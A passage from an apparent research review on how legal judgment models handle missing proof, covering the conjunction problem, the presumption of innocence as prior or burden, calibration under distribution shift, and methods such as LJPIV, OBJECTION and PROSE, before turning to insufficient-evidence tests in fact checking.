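In medicine, always giving the negative answer may be reckless. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the result should be positive when the probability of cancer is above 1/(1 + 10), or 0.091. A patient with a 20% probability of cancer should then have further tests, even though they are four times as likely to be healthy. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from osteoarthritis screening in which a miss is only twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. Using that threshold instead of choosing the more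 likely answer reduced the expected loss by 17.4%.

Suppose researchers delete the lesion from a cancer patient's record and the model changes its answer to "healthy". The model has responded to the evidence, but acting on its answer could be dangerous if the record is merely incomplete. In a criminal trial, the default verdict of not guilty is also the cautious one. In other fields, researchers have to work out which answer is cautious from the harm each possible error would cause.

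### Four elements at 95%

Some systems assess each element of a charge separately, so how they combine the results matters. If four elements are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The charge as a whole therefore falls below the ten-to-one threshold of 0.909, even though each element exceeds it. For the whole charge to reach the threshold, each element would need a probability of about 0.976.

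This is the conjunction problem, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised in 1977. It seems most serious in civil cases, where the standard of proof is 0.5. *The Conjunction Problem* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) gives the example of a claimant who proves each element to a probability of 0.6. If there are three independent elements, the whole claim has a probability of 0.216. The claimant either wins with a claim that is probably false or loses after meeting the standard on every element.

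One reply, from the legal scholar Edward Cheng, is to compare the whole claim with each specific alternative. If two independent elements each have a probability of 0.7, both hold with probability 0.49, each holds alone with probability 0.21, and neither holds with probability 0.09, so the claim is the most probable single account. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that the natural alternative is "at least one element fails", which has a probability of 0.51 and is therefore more probable than the claim.

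The statistician Philip Dawid proposes measuring how strongly the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. By this measure, several independent testimonies together can give more support than any one of them. Urbaniak replies that the problem can return when the evidence has to support the combined claim. Others drop the separate assessments and judge the whole story against all the evidence. Both supporters and opponents of legal probabilism can take this approach.

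The problem may be smaller in practice. *Death of Paradox* points out that often only one element is in dispute, and that disputed elements may not be independent. In the purse case, hiding the purse is evidence of both the conduct and the intent, so if one holds, the other probably does too. If four elements each have a probability of 0.95, their joint probability can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on how closely they are connected. If they are independent, it is about 0.81.

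The conjunction problem does not weaken the case for acquitting after a successful deletion, because the charge can never be more probable than its least probable element. If intent has a probability of 0.6, the charge has a probability of at most 0.6, however certain the other three elements are.

### Prior, threshold or burden of proof

Scholars have long disagreed about where the presumption of innocence fits into this scheme. It could set the prior, meaning the probability of guilt before any evidence, or the threshold for conviction. It could also be a rule about who has to prove what.

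Treating the presumption of innocence as a prior raises the question of which number to use. Dale discusses *State v. Skipper*, a criminal case in which the prosecution used evidence of paternity to prove guilt. The Supreme Court of Connecticut reasoned that the presumption would require a prior of zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so every defendant would go free. The court concluded that Bayes' rule was incompatible with the presumption. Dale replies that presuming innocence does not mean treating guilt as impossible.

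Posner proposed starting at even odds of guilt. Friedman, in *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds*, calls that choice arbitrary because the odds depend on how one lists the possibilities. Suppose an urn contains red, powder blue and royal blue balls in unknown numbers. The odds of drawing red are 1 to 1 if the options are red and blue, but 1 to 2 if each shade of blue counts separately. A charge classifier has the same problem, since its developers can list "innocent" alongside a single "guilty" option or alongside 202 separate charges.

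A very low prior seems closer to the presumption of innocence. One suggestion is 1 divided by the number of people who could have committed the crime, but it may be unclear whether there was a crime at all. Priors based on background information about the defendant could also make people from some groups easier to convict on the same evidence. *Reasonable doubt and the presumption of innocence* (1999) argues that a juror who followed both Bayes' rule and the law would virtually never reach a guilty verdict.

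A prosecution is also a kind of evidence. Dahlman (2016) notes in *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence* that a prior based purely on what one has reason to believe must account for the fact that prosecutors selected this defendant. A reader commenting on *What Bayesian prior should a jury have?* (2013) argues that if being charged raises the probability of guilt because prosecutors usually have strong evidence, then a weak case must lower it, even if the defence stays silent. Likewise, a model should assign a lower probability to guilt when a case lacks the information about intent that cases usually include.

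The philosopher Larry Laudan (2013) rejects the whole approach in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, arguing that the presumption of innocence concerns proof. Jurors can't make themselves believe someone is innocent without evidence, but they can easily accept that they have not yet seen any proof of guilt. American judges also tell jurors to keep presuming innocence until the prosecution has proved its case. That instruction would be odd if it concerned the probability of guilt, which normally rises as evidence accumulates.

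A commenter on Laudan's article, bayesrules, argues for separating the prior from the threshold for conviction. On this view, if a false conviction is 99 times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 0.99, and the prior is only the probability of guilt before the jury heard the evidence.

The two adjustments have the same effect on verdicts. A model returns a guilty verdict when the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence exceed C, so dividing the prior odds by ten produces the same verdicts as multiplying C by ten, although the stated probabilities differ. Neither adjustment makes the model check whether an element is missing.

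Dale proves more generally that any juror who acquits after hearing no testimony, and would convict after hearing some possible testimony, behaves exactly like someone who starts at even odds, follows Bayes' rule and convicts above a fixed threshold. Working backwards from the verdicts, Dale assigns a high probability of guilt to every set of testimony on which the juror convicts and a low one to every other set, then weights the sets so that the average probability is one half. The model fits even a juror who convicts whenever two witnesses have testified, whatever they say.

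By the same reasoning, a classifier could acquit on a blank page, convict on any text longer than 50 words, and still count as having an unbiased prior and a high threshold. A burden-of-proof rule is more demanding because it applies to each element, however probable guilt is overall. The legal scholar Dale Nance also requires the evidence to be reasonably complete, including everything one would expect from a conscientious investigation. The deletion test is closest to this view of the presumption of innocence.

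### Drift towards a constant

A shortened description may be unlike anything in the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which for an ordinary classifier matches the label frequencies in the training data.

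They observed this in eight datasets, only one of which was text. They propose that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, so the output depends mostly on the network's biases, which are fixed numbers it adds regardless of the input. Training tends to set these close to the best constant prediction.

The constant depends on training, so developers can choose one that leads to caution. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict a reward for each possible action: +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for always choosing any one of them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5. Abstaining earns 0, so a network whose predictions drift towards these averages will abstain. On four image datasets, these classifiers abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Standard classifiers,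 which had learned only to predict the label, almost never abstained.

On court data, the result would depend on the form of the task. A standard classifier would drift towards the frequencies of the charges, and almost no cases are labelled "innocent". With Kang and colleagues' rewards, a model choosing from a list of charges would drift towards abstaining as long as no charge made up more than 80% of the cases. None does in CAIL2018, where even the ten most common charges together make up slightly less than 80%. But if a model answered yes or no about one named charge, and "yes" was correct in nearly all of its training cases, always convicting would earn a positive reward on average. Preventing this would require more innocent cases or a much larger penalty.

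Drift towards the mix of charges in the training data probably doesn't explain the 2022 results, because Lawformer mostly stayed confident in the original charge. The shortened descriptions may not have been unfamiliar enough to cause it. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to this drift, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that some networks instead give increasingly extreme outputs as inputs move away from the training data. Drift toward a constant is more likely when the outputs are probabilities, which cannot grow without limit. The paper adds that this drift can be more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant than an absurd value.

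### Calibration when the inputs change

A model's calibration can also get worse on changed data, even where the model keeps some of its accuracy. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes this finding to earlier research by Ovadia and colleagues.

The simplest change is in the base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a worked example in which the share of positive cases shifts to 35%. Accuracy falls only modestly, but the ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.15. If nothing else has changed, there is an exact correction:

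new score = old score + ln(new odds / old odds)

The correction subtracts about 6.5 from every score when a yes-or-no charge model is trained at odds of 669 to 1 and used where guilt and innocence are equally common. A score of 7 (a probability of 99.9%) becomes 0.5 (about 62%). But the correction subtracts the same amount from complete and shortened descriptions, so it cannot separate them any better than a higher threshold can.

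Other changes are harder to correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used temperature scaling to calibrate satellite image classifiers on clear images, then tested them with clouds added. For one model under heavy cloud, the ECE was 0.400 without the scaling and 0.403 with it. Ensembles helped only partly.

Conformal prediction has a similar weakness. It returns a set of possible answers, with a mathematical guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one, provided that the calibration cases resemble the later ones. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight language models after changing only their settings, such as how much randomness they used in choosing words. In one group of results, the answer sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration, 63.9% on average when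 they didn't, and 50.8% in the worst combinations. The drop was much smaller on some other datasets.

Abstention also becomes less effective when the test data differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested a selective classifier for cancer detection on images from a different hospital system than its training images. The gap between its ranking of cases by confidence and a perfect ranking grew, so declining the least confident cases removed fewer of the errors.

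To handle missing evidence, Li and colleagues prepare versions of each question with different parts of the evidence, have a model answer each version several times, and train it to predict how often it will be right. On emergency hospital cases, they compared this method with a simple rescaling of Kimi K2.6's confidence. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, and AUROC measures how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

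| Confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.219 | 0.686 |
| Rescaled | 0.124 | 0.686 |
| Trained on varied evidence | 0.105 | 0.844 |

Rescaling greatly improved the probabilities but did not change the ranking at all. Training on varied evidence improved both.

Whether this method helped with charge prediction would depend on the labels. Li and colleagues keep the same correct answer for every version of a question, since a patient has the same disease whether or not the doctor has seen the scan. Using the court's original verdict as the correct answer for every version of a case would have the same flaw as ROAR with unchanged labels and would train the model to convict without proof.

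## Attempts to make models acquit when proof is missing

Court data contains almost no acquittals for a model to learn from, so researchers have looked for other ways to correct the bias toward guilty verdicts. Zhang and colleagues rewrote real cases so that the defendant was innocent, then trained models on them. Jeong and Lee left the model unchanged and had it argue for the defence before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues edited some of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

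### Writing innocence into real cases

Zhang and colleagues tested DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal language model whose training cases had all ended in conviction. It was right in 61.07% of guilty cases and in none of the innocent ones. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect in LawLLM-7B, a version of the same model. On cases that prosecutors had dropped for insufficient evidence, it scored an F1 of 0.04, while the general-purpose model it was built on scored 0.29.

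To supply the missing cases, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called LJPIV from three Chinese collections:

1. A language model that had studied about 100 annotated cases picked out the sentences that mattered to the verdict.
2. For a random half of the cases, a program looked up the law on the charge, and a language model rewrote those sentences to make the defendant innocent. It could shrink a quantity below the legal threshold, for example, or add an attack that justified the defendant's violence.
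3. The language model checked its own work for contradictions. Five legal annotators then inspected random samples and corrected them, over five rounds.

Of every five innocent cases, three fail at the offence stage, one has a justification such as self-defence, and one has a defendant who is not culpable. The language model sometimes made mistakes in the rewriting, such as treating a fracture as a minor injury. Some labels are also doubtful. The dataset treats being deaf, mute or blind as a ground for innocence, but under Chinese criminal law these conditions only allow a court to reduce or waive the punishment.

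The training set has 1,120 cases. For each one, the model learns to answer three questions: which charge applies, if any; whether there was self-defence or necessity; and whether the defendant was under age, had a relevant disability, or was too mentally ill to be responsible. It convicts only if it names a charge and answers "no" to the other two questions.

On new cases from the same collection, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B from 29.82% to 86.96%. A version that learned only the final verdict, without the three questions, reached 82.68%, so most of the gain did not depend on the questions. Accuracy was lower on the other two collections, at 68.00% and 56.25%. Half of the defendants in each are innocent, so a model that acquitted everyone would score 50%.

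### Why one error rate is not enough

A model can reduce its false guilty rate (FGR) just by acquitting more people, but this raises its false not-guilty rate (FNR). Adding the two rates gives a quick check. A model that ignores the text and convicts 30% of defendants at random has an FGR of 30% and an FNR of 70%. The two rates add up to 100% whatever share such a model convicts, while a perfect model's rates add up to zero.

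Jeong and Lee compared several prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, without any training, on LJPIV's test cases.

| Prompt | FGR | FNR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.64% | 70.36% | 100.00 |
| Facts sorted under four headings | 56.07% | 21.79% | 77.86 |
| Three legal stages | 17.86% | 78.21% | 96.07 |
| Headings and stages | 53.21% | 3.93% | 57.14 |
| Headings, stages and a defence lawyer | 10.71% | 33.93% | 44.64 |

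The three-stage prompt has the second-lowest FGR, but it barely separates guilty from innocent defendants. With the plain question, the model convicted exactly the same share of each group. Jeong and Lee's own method, OBJECTION (last row), did best on both the FGR and the sum.

### A defence lawyer at each stage

OBJECTION uses one language model in two roles, judge and defence lawyer. It begins with the offence stage:

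1. The model sorts the facts under four headings: subject, object, act and mental state.
2. As judge, it decides whether the facts meet the definition of an offence and gives reasons.
3. As lawyer, it reads the facts and the decision and writes a defence. It has to quote the facts, and it can reply "No Objection" if it finds nothing to dispute.
4. As judge again, it accepts only the defence points that agree with the facts, then gives its final answer for the stage.

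If that answer is no, the defendant goes free. Otherwise, the model repeats the last three steps for unlawfulness and then for culpability.

Jeong and Lee follow one real case through the process. After a quarrel over gambling, a 76-year-old man returned to the defendant's home with a knife, threatened to kill him and cut him. Somebody took the knife away, and the defendant pinned the man to the floor for about ten minutes, with a knee on his neck, and called the police twice. The man died. In the role of judge, the model first ruled that the danger had passed and the restraint was excessive. In the role of lawyer, it cited facts already in the original description: the man was still struggling and making threats, and the defendant had asked the police why they had not come. The model then accepted self-defence.

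On LJPIV cases from a second collection, ELAM, the FGR was 23.20% with the lawyer, 56.40% with a neutral reviewer in its place, and 38.80% with the lawyer simply removed. Removing the lawyer also cut the FNR from 21.60% to 2.00%, so the sum of the two rates was slightly lower without it. Jeong and Lee therefore describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the boundary between verdicts, rather than as an aid to reasoning. On the first collection, however, the lawyer reduced both rates.

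### Real acquittals from South Korea

Invented innocent cases may contain clues to the verdict that real ones lack. In one LJPIV case, a husband chokes his wife to stop her jumping off a building, keeps going until she stops reacting, and locks the door so that nobody can hurt her. A model could learn to acquit whenever a story contains a strained excuse like this.

Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean trial courts, a dataset they call Natural Innocent. It has 1,291 convictions and 2,121 acquittals. In 1,464 of the acquittals, the court found that the offence was not established, often for lack of proof. The table shows results for models built on Qwen2.5-7B. In the debate method, three copies of the model exchange arguments about the verdict without fixed sides.

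| Method | FGR | FNR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LJPIV model | 82.93% | 50.12% | 133.05 |
| Headings and stages, no lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% | 94.48 |
| Debate | 42.95% | 5.34% | 48.29 |
| OBJECTION | 16.69% | 31.29% | 47.98 |

The LJPIV model had an FGR of 9.29% on synthetic cases from the collection it trained on. On the Korean cases, it convicted 83% of the innocent defendants and 50% of the guilty ones, which is worse than a model that ignored the text would do. Synthetic cues are probably not the only cause of this decline, because the Korean cases also came from a country with different laws and styles of judgment. The model's FGR was already 47.60% on ELAM, where the innocent cases are Chinese and synthetic.

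OBJECTION and the debate method have almost the same sum but make different mistakes. OBJECTION convicted about 354 innocent defendants and acquitted 404 guilty ones, while the debate method convicted about 911 innocent defendants and acquitted 69 guilty ones. If a false conviction counts as ten false acquittals, OBJECTION's weighted error total is less than half the debate method's.

Some of this caution was accidental. Of the 404 false acquittals, the model made 370 at the offence stage. In roughly 68% of those, or about 250 cases, it wrote that the elements were satisfied but then answered "no". The same mismatch in an innocent defendant's case would count as a correct acquittal, and Jeong and Lee do not report how often that happened.

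The Korean cases also differ slightly from a test of missing proof because their descriptions come from the prosecution's charges, which can allege every element even where the court later found the evidence too weak. In such cases, the text omits no element, so a model that acquits may be correct about the outcome without having detected any gap.

The lawyer's effect varied with the underlying model. With Gemma-2-9B, the FGR on the Korean cases fell from 90.19% to 29.89%, while the FNR rose from 1.16% to 36.10%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the FGR instead rose from 36.73% to 46.39%, while the FNR fell from 45.08% to 19.05%.

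### The lawyer and the trained model together

LJPIV changes the training and OBJECTION changes the prompts, so the two can be combined. Jeong and Lee added the lawyer to the LJPIV model and tested it on ELAM. The FGR fell from 47.60% to 0.40%, the lowest of any system they tested on that collection, but the FNR rose from 2.40% to 99.60%. The combined system therefore convicted guilty and innocent defendants at the same rate, 0.4%. Jeong and Lee's explanation is that the model had already been trained to look for innocence, and the lawyer strengthened that tendency until the model acquitted almost everyone.

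### Matched pairs and pairwise safe repair

Overall error rates can't show whether a model acquits the right people for the right reason. Matched pairs are a closer test, because the two versions of each case share nearly all their text.

Wang and colleagues built 11,478 pairs of cases for CAIL-MC, covering 261 charges. Each pair consists of a real conviction from CAIL and a second version, written by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which the charge fails. If a man injured somebody, for example, in the second version he could be fending off an attack in progress. They told the model not to use phrases such as "not guilty". Two criminal law students independently reviewed each of 12,564 candidate pairs. The students agreed on 88%, and a law professor decided the rest.

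A correction should change the verdict on the second version and leave the first alone. To measure this, Wang and colleagues take the pairs in which the original model finds the charge established in both versions. They then calculate three rates for the corrected model:

- Repair is the share of these pairs in which it now rejects the charge in the second version.
- Retention is the share in which it still accepts the charge in the first version.
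- Pairwise safe repair is the share in which it does both.

A model that acquits everyone has a repair rate of 100% and a retention rate of 0%, so its pairwise safe repair is 0%. Pairwise safe repair has to be counted pair by pair because the other two rates don't determine it. If repair and retention are both 80%, it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the failures fall in the same pairs.

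### Editing the weights

Wang and colleagues propose PROSE, a method that uses these pairs to make a limited change to a model. Each layer of a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes a text. PROSE changes the activations in one layer, the 22nd of 36 in Qwen3-8B, at the last three positions before the answer.

1. The researchers take training pairs that the model already judges correctly and compare the activations for the two versions. The differences show how the model represents a failed charge.
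2. For each pair with a wrongful conviction, they look for a change in the activations that would push the score s for the second version just below zero. This change combines the pattern from the correct pairs with the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. They weaken the part of the change that would also lower the scores of sound convictions.
4. They calculate a change in the layer's weights that produces the desired activations and disturbs a set of protected cases as little as possible. The protected cases include sound convictions and charges that the model already rejects correctly.

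They repeat this for the offence, unlawfulness and culpability stages in turn. The calculation in the last step minimises a total of three penalties, each with its own weight:

total = error on the cases to repair + size of the weight change + disturbance to the protected cases

In the third step, Wang and colleagues removed only a fifth of the harmful part. Removing all of it would protect sound convictions better, but on Qwen3-8B only 10% to 20% of the wrongful convictions could then be repaired, compared with 71% to 83% without any removal. The penalty for disturbing protected cases mattered more. Without it, the edited GLM-4-9B repaired 99.81% of the wrongful convictions but retained only 2.90% of the sound ones.

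PROSE was compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the model to give the right verdict on both versions in each of 9,181 pairs. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on new pairs.

| Method | Repair | Retention | Pairwise safe repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.27% | 100.00% | 96.27% |
| PROSE | 85.25% | 90.76% | 76.34% |
| OBJECTION | 89.14% | 61.59% | 53.81% |

OBJECTION repaired slightly more wrongful convictions than PROSE but lost many more sound convictions. On GLM-4-9B, pairwise safe repair was 62.16% for PROSE and 36.68% for OBJECTION.

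### Fine-tuning that made the deletion results worse

Fine-tuning reached 98.87% accuracy on the pairs with Qwen3-8B and 98.78% with GLM-4-9B. Wang and colleagues then tested the same models on the other part of CAIL-MC, which contains the LeCaRD and Criminal-S cases at four levels of evidence.

The fine-tuned models classified the charge as established in 94% to 97% of the texts that did not support it. On Criminal-S, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's FGR from 63.00% to 96.50%. Fine-tuning made the model worse at detecting missing proof, even though it almost never made a mistake when a text contained a reason to acquit.

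This may be because each second version contains a fact that defeats the charge, such as the defendant's young age or an attack by the victim. A model can therefore judge nearly every pair correctly by convicting unless it finds a sign of innocence. Some signs are easy to spot. For instance, the instructions required every second version that relied on mental illness to mention a forensic psychiatric evaluation. A text with evidence deleted contains no such sign, so a model following this rule would convict.

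This rule is also legally correct for the roughly 64% of pairs that depend on a justification or on culpability, since a court does not normally acquit because a file doesn't mention self-defence or mental illness. But the rule is wrong for the elements of the offence, which the prosecution has to prove. The remaining pairs concern those elements, but they replace a fact with a contrary one instead of removing it.

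The scores fit this explanation. On the CAIL cases that Wang and colleagues rewrote at three levels of evidence, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B accepted every bare accusation, and its average score was higher for the accusation alone (4.84) than for the full facts (4.59). Raising the threshold could not correct this. At a threshold where the model accepted only 12.5% of the accusations, it accepted only 18.7% of the full descriptions.

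Fine-tuning on the same pairs can also produce the opposite error, in which the model rejects charges that the evidence supports. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the pairs with LJPIV's three questions. On the deletion cases, this model rejected 80.71% of the supported charges from LeCaRD and 87.75% of those from Criminal-S. Neither form of training taught the model to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

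### PROSE and OBJECTION on deleted evidence

Wang and colleagues also tested both PROSE and OBJECTION on these cases.

| Model | Cases | OBJECTION FGR | OBJECTION FNR | PROSE FGR | PROSE FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LeCaRD | 15.00% | 37.86% | 45.71% | 13.57% |
| Qwen3-8B | Criminal-S | 20.50% | 32.75% | 49.50% | 13.75% |
| GLM-4-9B | LeCaRD | 16.43% | 64.29% | 47.86% | 18.57% |
| GLM-4-9B | Criminal-S | 17.00% | 44.25% | 48.75% | 7.50% |

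PROSE still accepted nearly half of the unsupported charges, compared with 63% to 85% for the unedited models. OBJECTION accepted far fewer unsupported charges but rejected many more supported ones. The sum of these two error rates was lower for OBJECTION on Qwen3-8B and for PROSE on GLM-4-9B.

Whether OBJECTION or PROSE is better depends on how bad each type of error is. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported charges, OBJECTION is better in all four rows once a false conviction is about one and a half times as bad as a false acquittal. If a false conviction is ten times as bad, however, acquitting everyone is better than using either. Counting each false acquittal as 1 penalty point and each false conviction as 10, acquitting everyone would incur 100 points for 100 charges of each kind, compared with at least 188 for OBJECTION and at least 470 for PROSE.

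These FGRs also count bare accusations, so they only set limits on the rate for insufficient descriptions. With Qwen3-8B on Criminal-S, OBJECTION accepted at most 41% of the insufficient descriptions, even if all its false convictions came from them. It accepted 67% of the supported texts, so it did respond to the missing evidence.

PROSE probably responded less. On the rewritten CAIL cases, the edited Qwen3-8B accepted 10.3% of bare accusations. If it accepted a similar share on Criminal-S, its FGR of 49.50% implies that it accepted almost 90% of the insufficient descriptions, about the same as its rate for supported ones. Wang and colleagues do not give separate rates, but they report that the average score for insufficient descriptions stayed slightly above zero. Much of PROSE's improvement may therefore come from rejecting accusations with no facts.

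The comparison is somewhat unfair to OBJECTION, which consists entirely of instructions, because Wang and colleagues used base models, which have had no special training in following instructions. However, PROSE answers in a single pass once the edit is in place, while the methods that add reasoning when the model answers, including OBJECTION, took 47 to 467 times as long.

### A uniform shift towards acquittal

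PROSE's lower FGR could come from a general reluctance to convict. To check, Wang and colleagues compared it with the simplest possible correction, which subtracts the same amount from every score:

new score = s − ξ

They chose ξ (0.69 for Qwen3-8B and 0.17 for GLM-4-9B) so that the shift corrected the same share of wrongful convictions as PROSE on the matched-pair test. On Qwen3-8B, PROSE then lost 8.5% of the original model's sound convictions and the shift lost 17.5%. On GLM-4-9B, the losses were 7.1% and 24.3%.

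PROSE is therefore more selective than a higher threshold, but it still lowers the scores of both versions in a typical pair. With Qwen3-8B, the median fall was 0.51 for the version where the charge fails and 0.47 for the one where it holds. Its advantage comes mainly from changing the scores of some pairs much more than others.

The rewritten CAIL cases show how each correction changes Qwen3-8B's response to evidence. The table gives the share of texts in which the model found the charge established.

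| Correction | Accusation only | Some facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Uniform shift | 0.2% | 34.8% | 69.4% |
| PROSE | 10.3% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

With the shift, the model rejected almost every bare accusation, but also 30.6% of the complete descriptions. The average difference in score between an accusation and the full facts stayed at 0.58. PROSE raised this difference to 0.74, a real but modest increase in the model's sensitivity to evidence.

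### Larger and newer models

Nearly all of these results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Jeong and Lee also tried OBJECTION on two commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares the FGR for the prompt with headings and stages before and after they added the lawyer.

| Model | Synthetic cases, without | Synthetic cases, with | Korean cases, without | Korean cases, with |
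|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.36% | 21.43% | 59.71% | 58.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.07% | 36.07% | 76.75% | 61.95% |

On the real acquittals, the lawyer made almost no difference to GPT-4.1-mini's results, and the debate method did slightly better, at 54.92%. Jeong and Lee do not report the FNR for these models, so it is unclear whether the reductions came with more false negatives. They note that the commercial models contradicted their own reasoning much less often than the small models did. This could partly explain the commercial models' smaller gains, if some of the small models' acquittals were accidental.

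There appears to be no published deletion test, or test on real acquittals, of the frontier models released in late 2026. The closest evidence is Lu and colleagues' benchmark of prosecutors' decisions, which tested models from earlier in the year and offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer. They also varied how much reasoning each model did on a balanced sample of 100 cases. GPT-5.4's F1 score for insufficient evidence rose from 0.66 without extra reasoning to 0.77 at a medium setting, then fell to 0.47 at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.88 and 0.89 at all three of its settings. More reasoning therefore does not reliably improve how well models identify insufficient evidence, although Gemini's score was already high.

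*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5, as simulated jurors in 500 invented American cases. The cases were deliberately arguable and have no correct verdict, so they cannot provide an FGR, but they do show how newer models react to a plea from the defence. Adding a defendant's statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. These statements were partly emotional appeals, unlike the arguments from OBJECTION's lawyer, which have to quote the facts.

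Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the shortened descriptions for CAIL-MC but do not report what verdicts the model would give on them.

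## Deletion tests where the model may answer "not enough information"

A charge classifier has to convict or acquit, and acquittal is the right answer when an element has no proof. Fact checking usually has no such default, because a claim could still be true when the evidence about it is missing, so "false" would be as unjustified as "true". Researchers in fact checking, question answering and medicine therefore often give models a third answer, such as "not enough information", and expect models to choose it after necessary information is removed. This is a form of abstention, but the third answer can itself be right or wrong.

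The "not enough information" option helps most when a model has no relevant evidence. Models use it much less reliably when the remaining text is on the right subject but lacks the decisive fact.

### Removing phrases from the evidence for a claim

A fact-checking model takes a claim and some evidence and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They trained each model on three datasets built from Wikipedia: FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer. HoVer has only two labels, so its "not supported" label covers both refuted claims and claims with too little evidence.

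The researchers removed either a whole sentence or a phrase whose removal leaves the sentence grammatical. They used standard language software to find these phrases, which included dates, numbers, adverbs, adjectives, prepositional phrases and subordinate clauses. For example, one claim is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. The evidence sentence gives the year as 1935, which refutes the claim. Without "in 1935", the sentence is still fluent and names Dempster, but it no longer shows whether the claim is true.

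Some deletions don't change whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, the evidence for the claim that Efraim Diveroli was sentenced to federal prison includes a sentence of four years. Removing "four" leaves the claim fully supported, so people had to judge whether the remaining evidence was enough.

Atanasova and colleagues built the SufficientFacts dataset from cases that all three models had classified correctly using the complete evidence. After the deletions, they drew 1,000 cases in which all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient, 1,000 in which all three classified it as insufficient, and 1,000 in which their classifications differed. Three annotators, who had passed a qualification test, judged whether each shortened text was still sufficient, without using their own knowledge of the subject. Their agreement was high (kappa = 0.81).

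| Models' view of the shortened evidence | Cases | Insufficient according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All three: sufficient | 1,000 | 430 |
| Divided | 1,000 | 823 |
| All three: insufficient | 1,000 | 972 |

The models were nearly always right when they agreed that something was missing, but wrong 43% of the time when they agreed that nothing was. The annotators still found enough evidence in 775 of the 3,000 shortened texts. If the researchers had expected "not enough information" after every deletion, as An and colleagues expected "innocent", they would have mislabelled about a quarter of this sample.

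The models detected 63% of missing dates, their best result, and 21% of missing adverbial modifiers, their worst. Adverbs are difficult because evidence without them can still match nearly every word of the claim, as when "heavily" is missing from the evidence for a claim that someone "heavily revised" a screenplay. These percentages depend on how the researchers selected the cases, so they do not estimate how often a model would miss a random deletion.

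The models were better at detecting insufficient evidence when all of it was replaced. The researchers gave them passages that belonged to other claims but shared words with the claim in question. Before any special training, the models correctly classified these passages as insufficient in 70% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

### Training on shortened evidence

Atanasova and colleagues also used deletions to train the models, without paying anyone to label the new examples:

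1. They removed phrases or sentences from the evidence in a training case.
2. They kept the shortened version only if the two models not being trained both found it insufficient, and labelled it accordingly.
3. They added a distracting sentence, which shared many words with the claim, to the complete evidence. This version kept its original label.
4. They used the distracting sentence alone as another example of insufficient evidence.

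These examples were either added to the training set or used for contrastive learning, which pushes a model's internal representations of complete and incomplete evidence apart. Adding them to the training set was simpler and usually worked better. BERT's F1 score on SufficientFacts rose from 58.2 to 75.0 for HoVer and from 58.5 to 72.9 for VitaminC. On the ordinary test sets, no model gained more than about 2.6 points.

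A model could have used length as a shortcut here, because the insufficient examples were shorter than the complete evidence and the distracting sentence made the sufficient ones longer. SufficientFacts partly guards against this because all of its texts are shortened, so a model that rejected every short text would fail on the 775 that still contain enough information.

The training also reduced guessing from the claim alone, which is comparable to convicting someone on an accusation without evidence. Before this training, BERT gave a verdict without any evidence on 36% of the HoVer claims in SufficientFacts, and afterwards it did so on less than 1%.

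The same method might be hard to use for charge prediction. It relies on two models to detect when evidence is insufficient and so supply examples for a third. Because charge models almost always predict a guilty verdict, they would supply very few.

### Evidence that the system found but did not use

A fact-checking system can wrongly answer "not enough information" because its search missed the evidence or because it had the evidence and did not use it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* They had Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, judge 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims.

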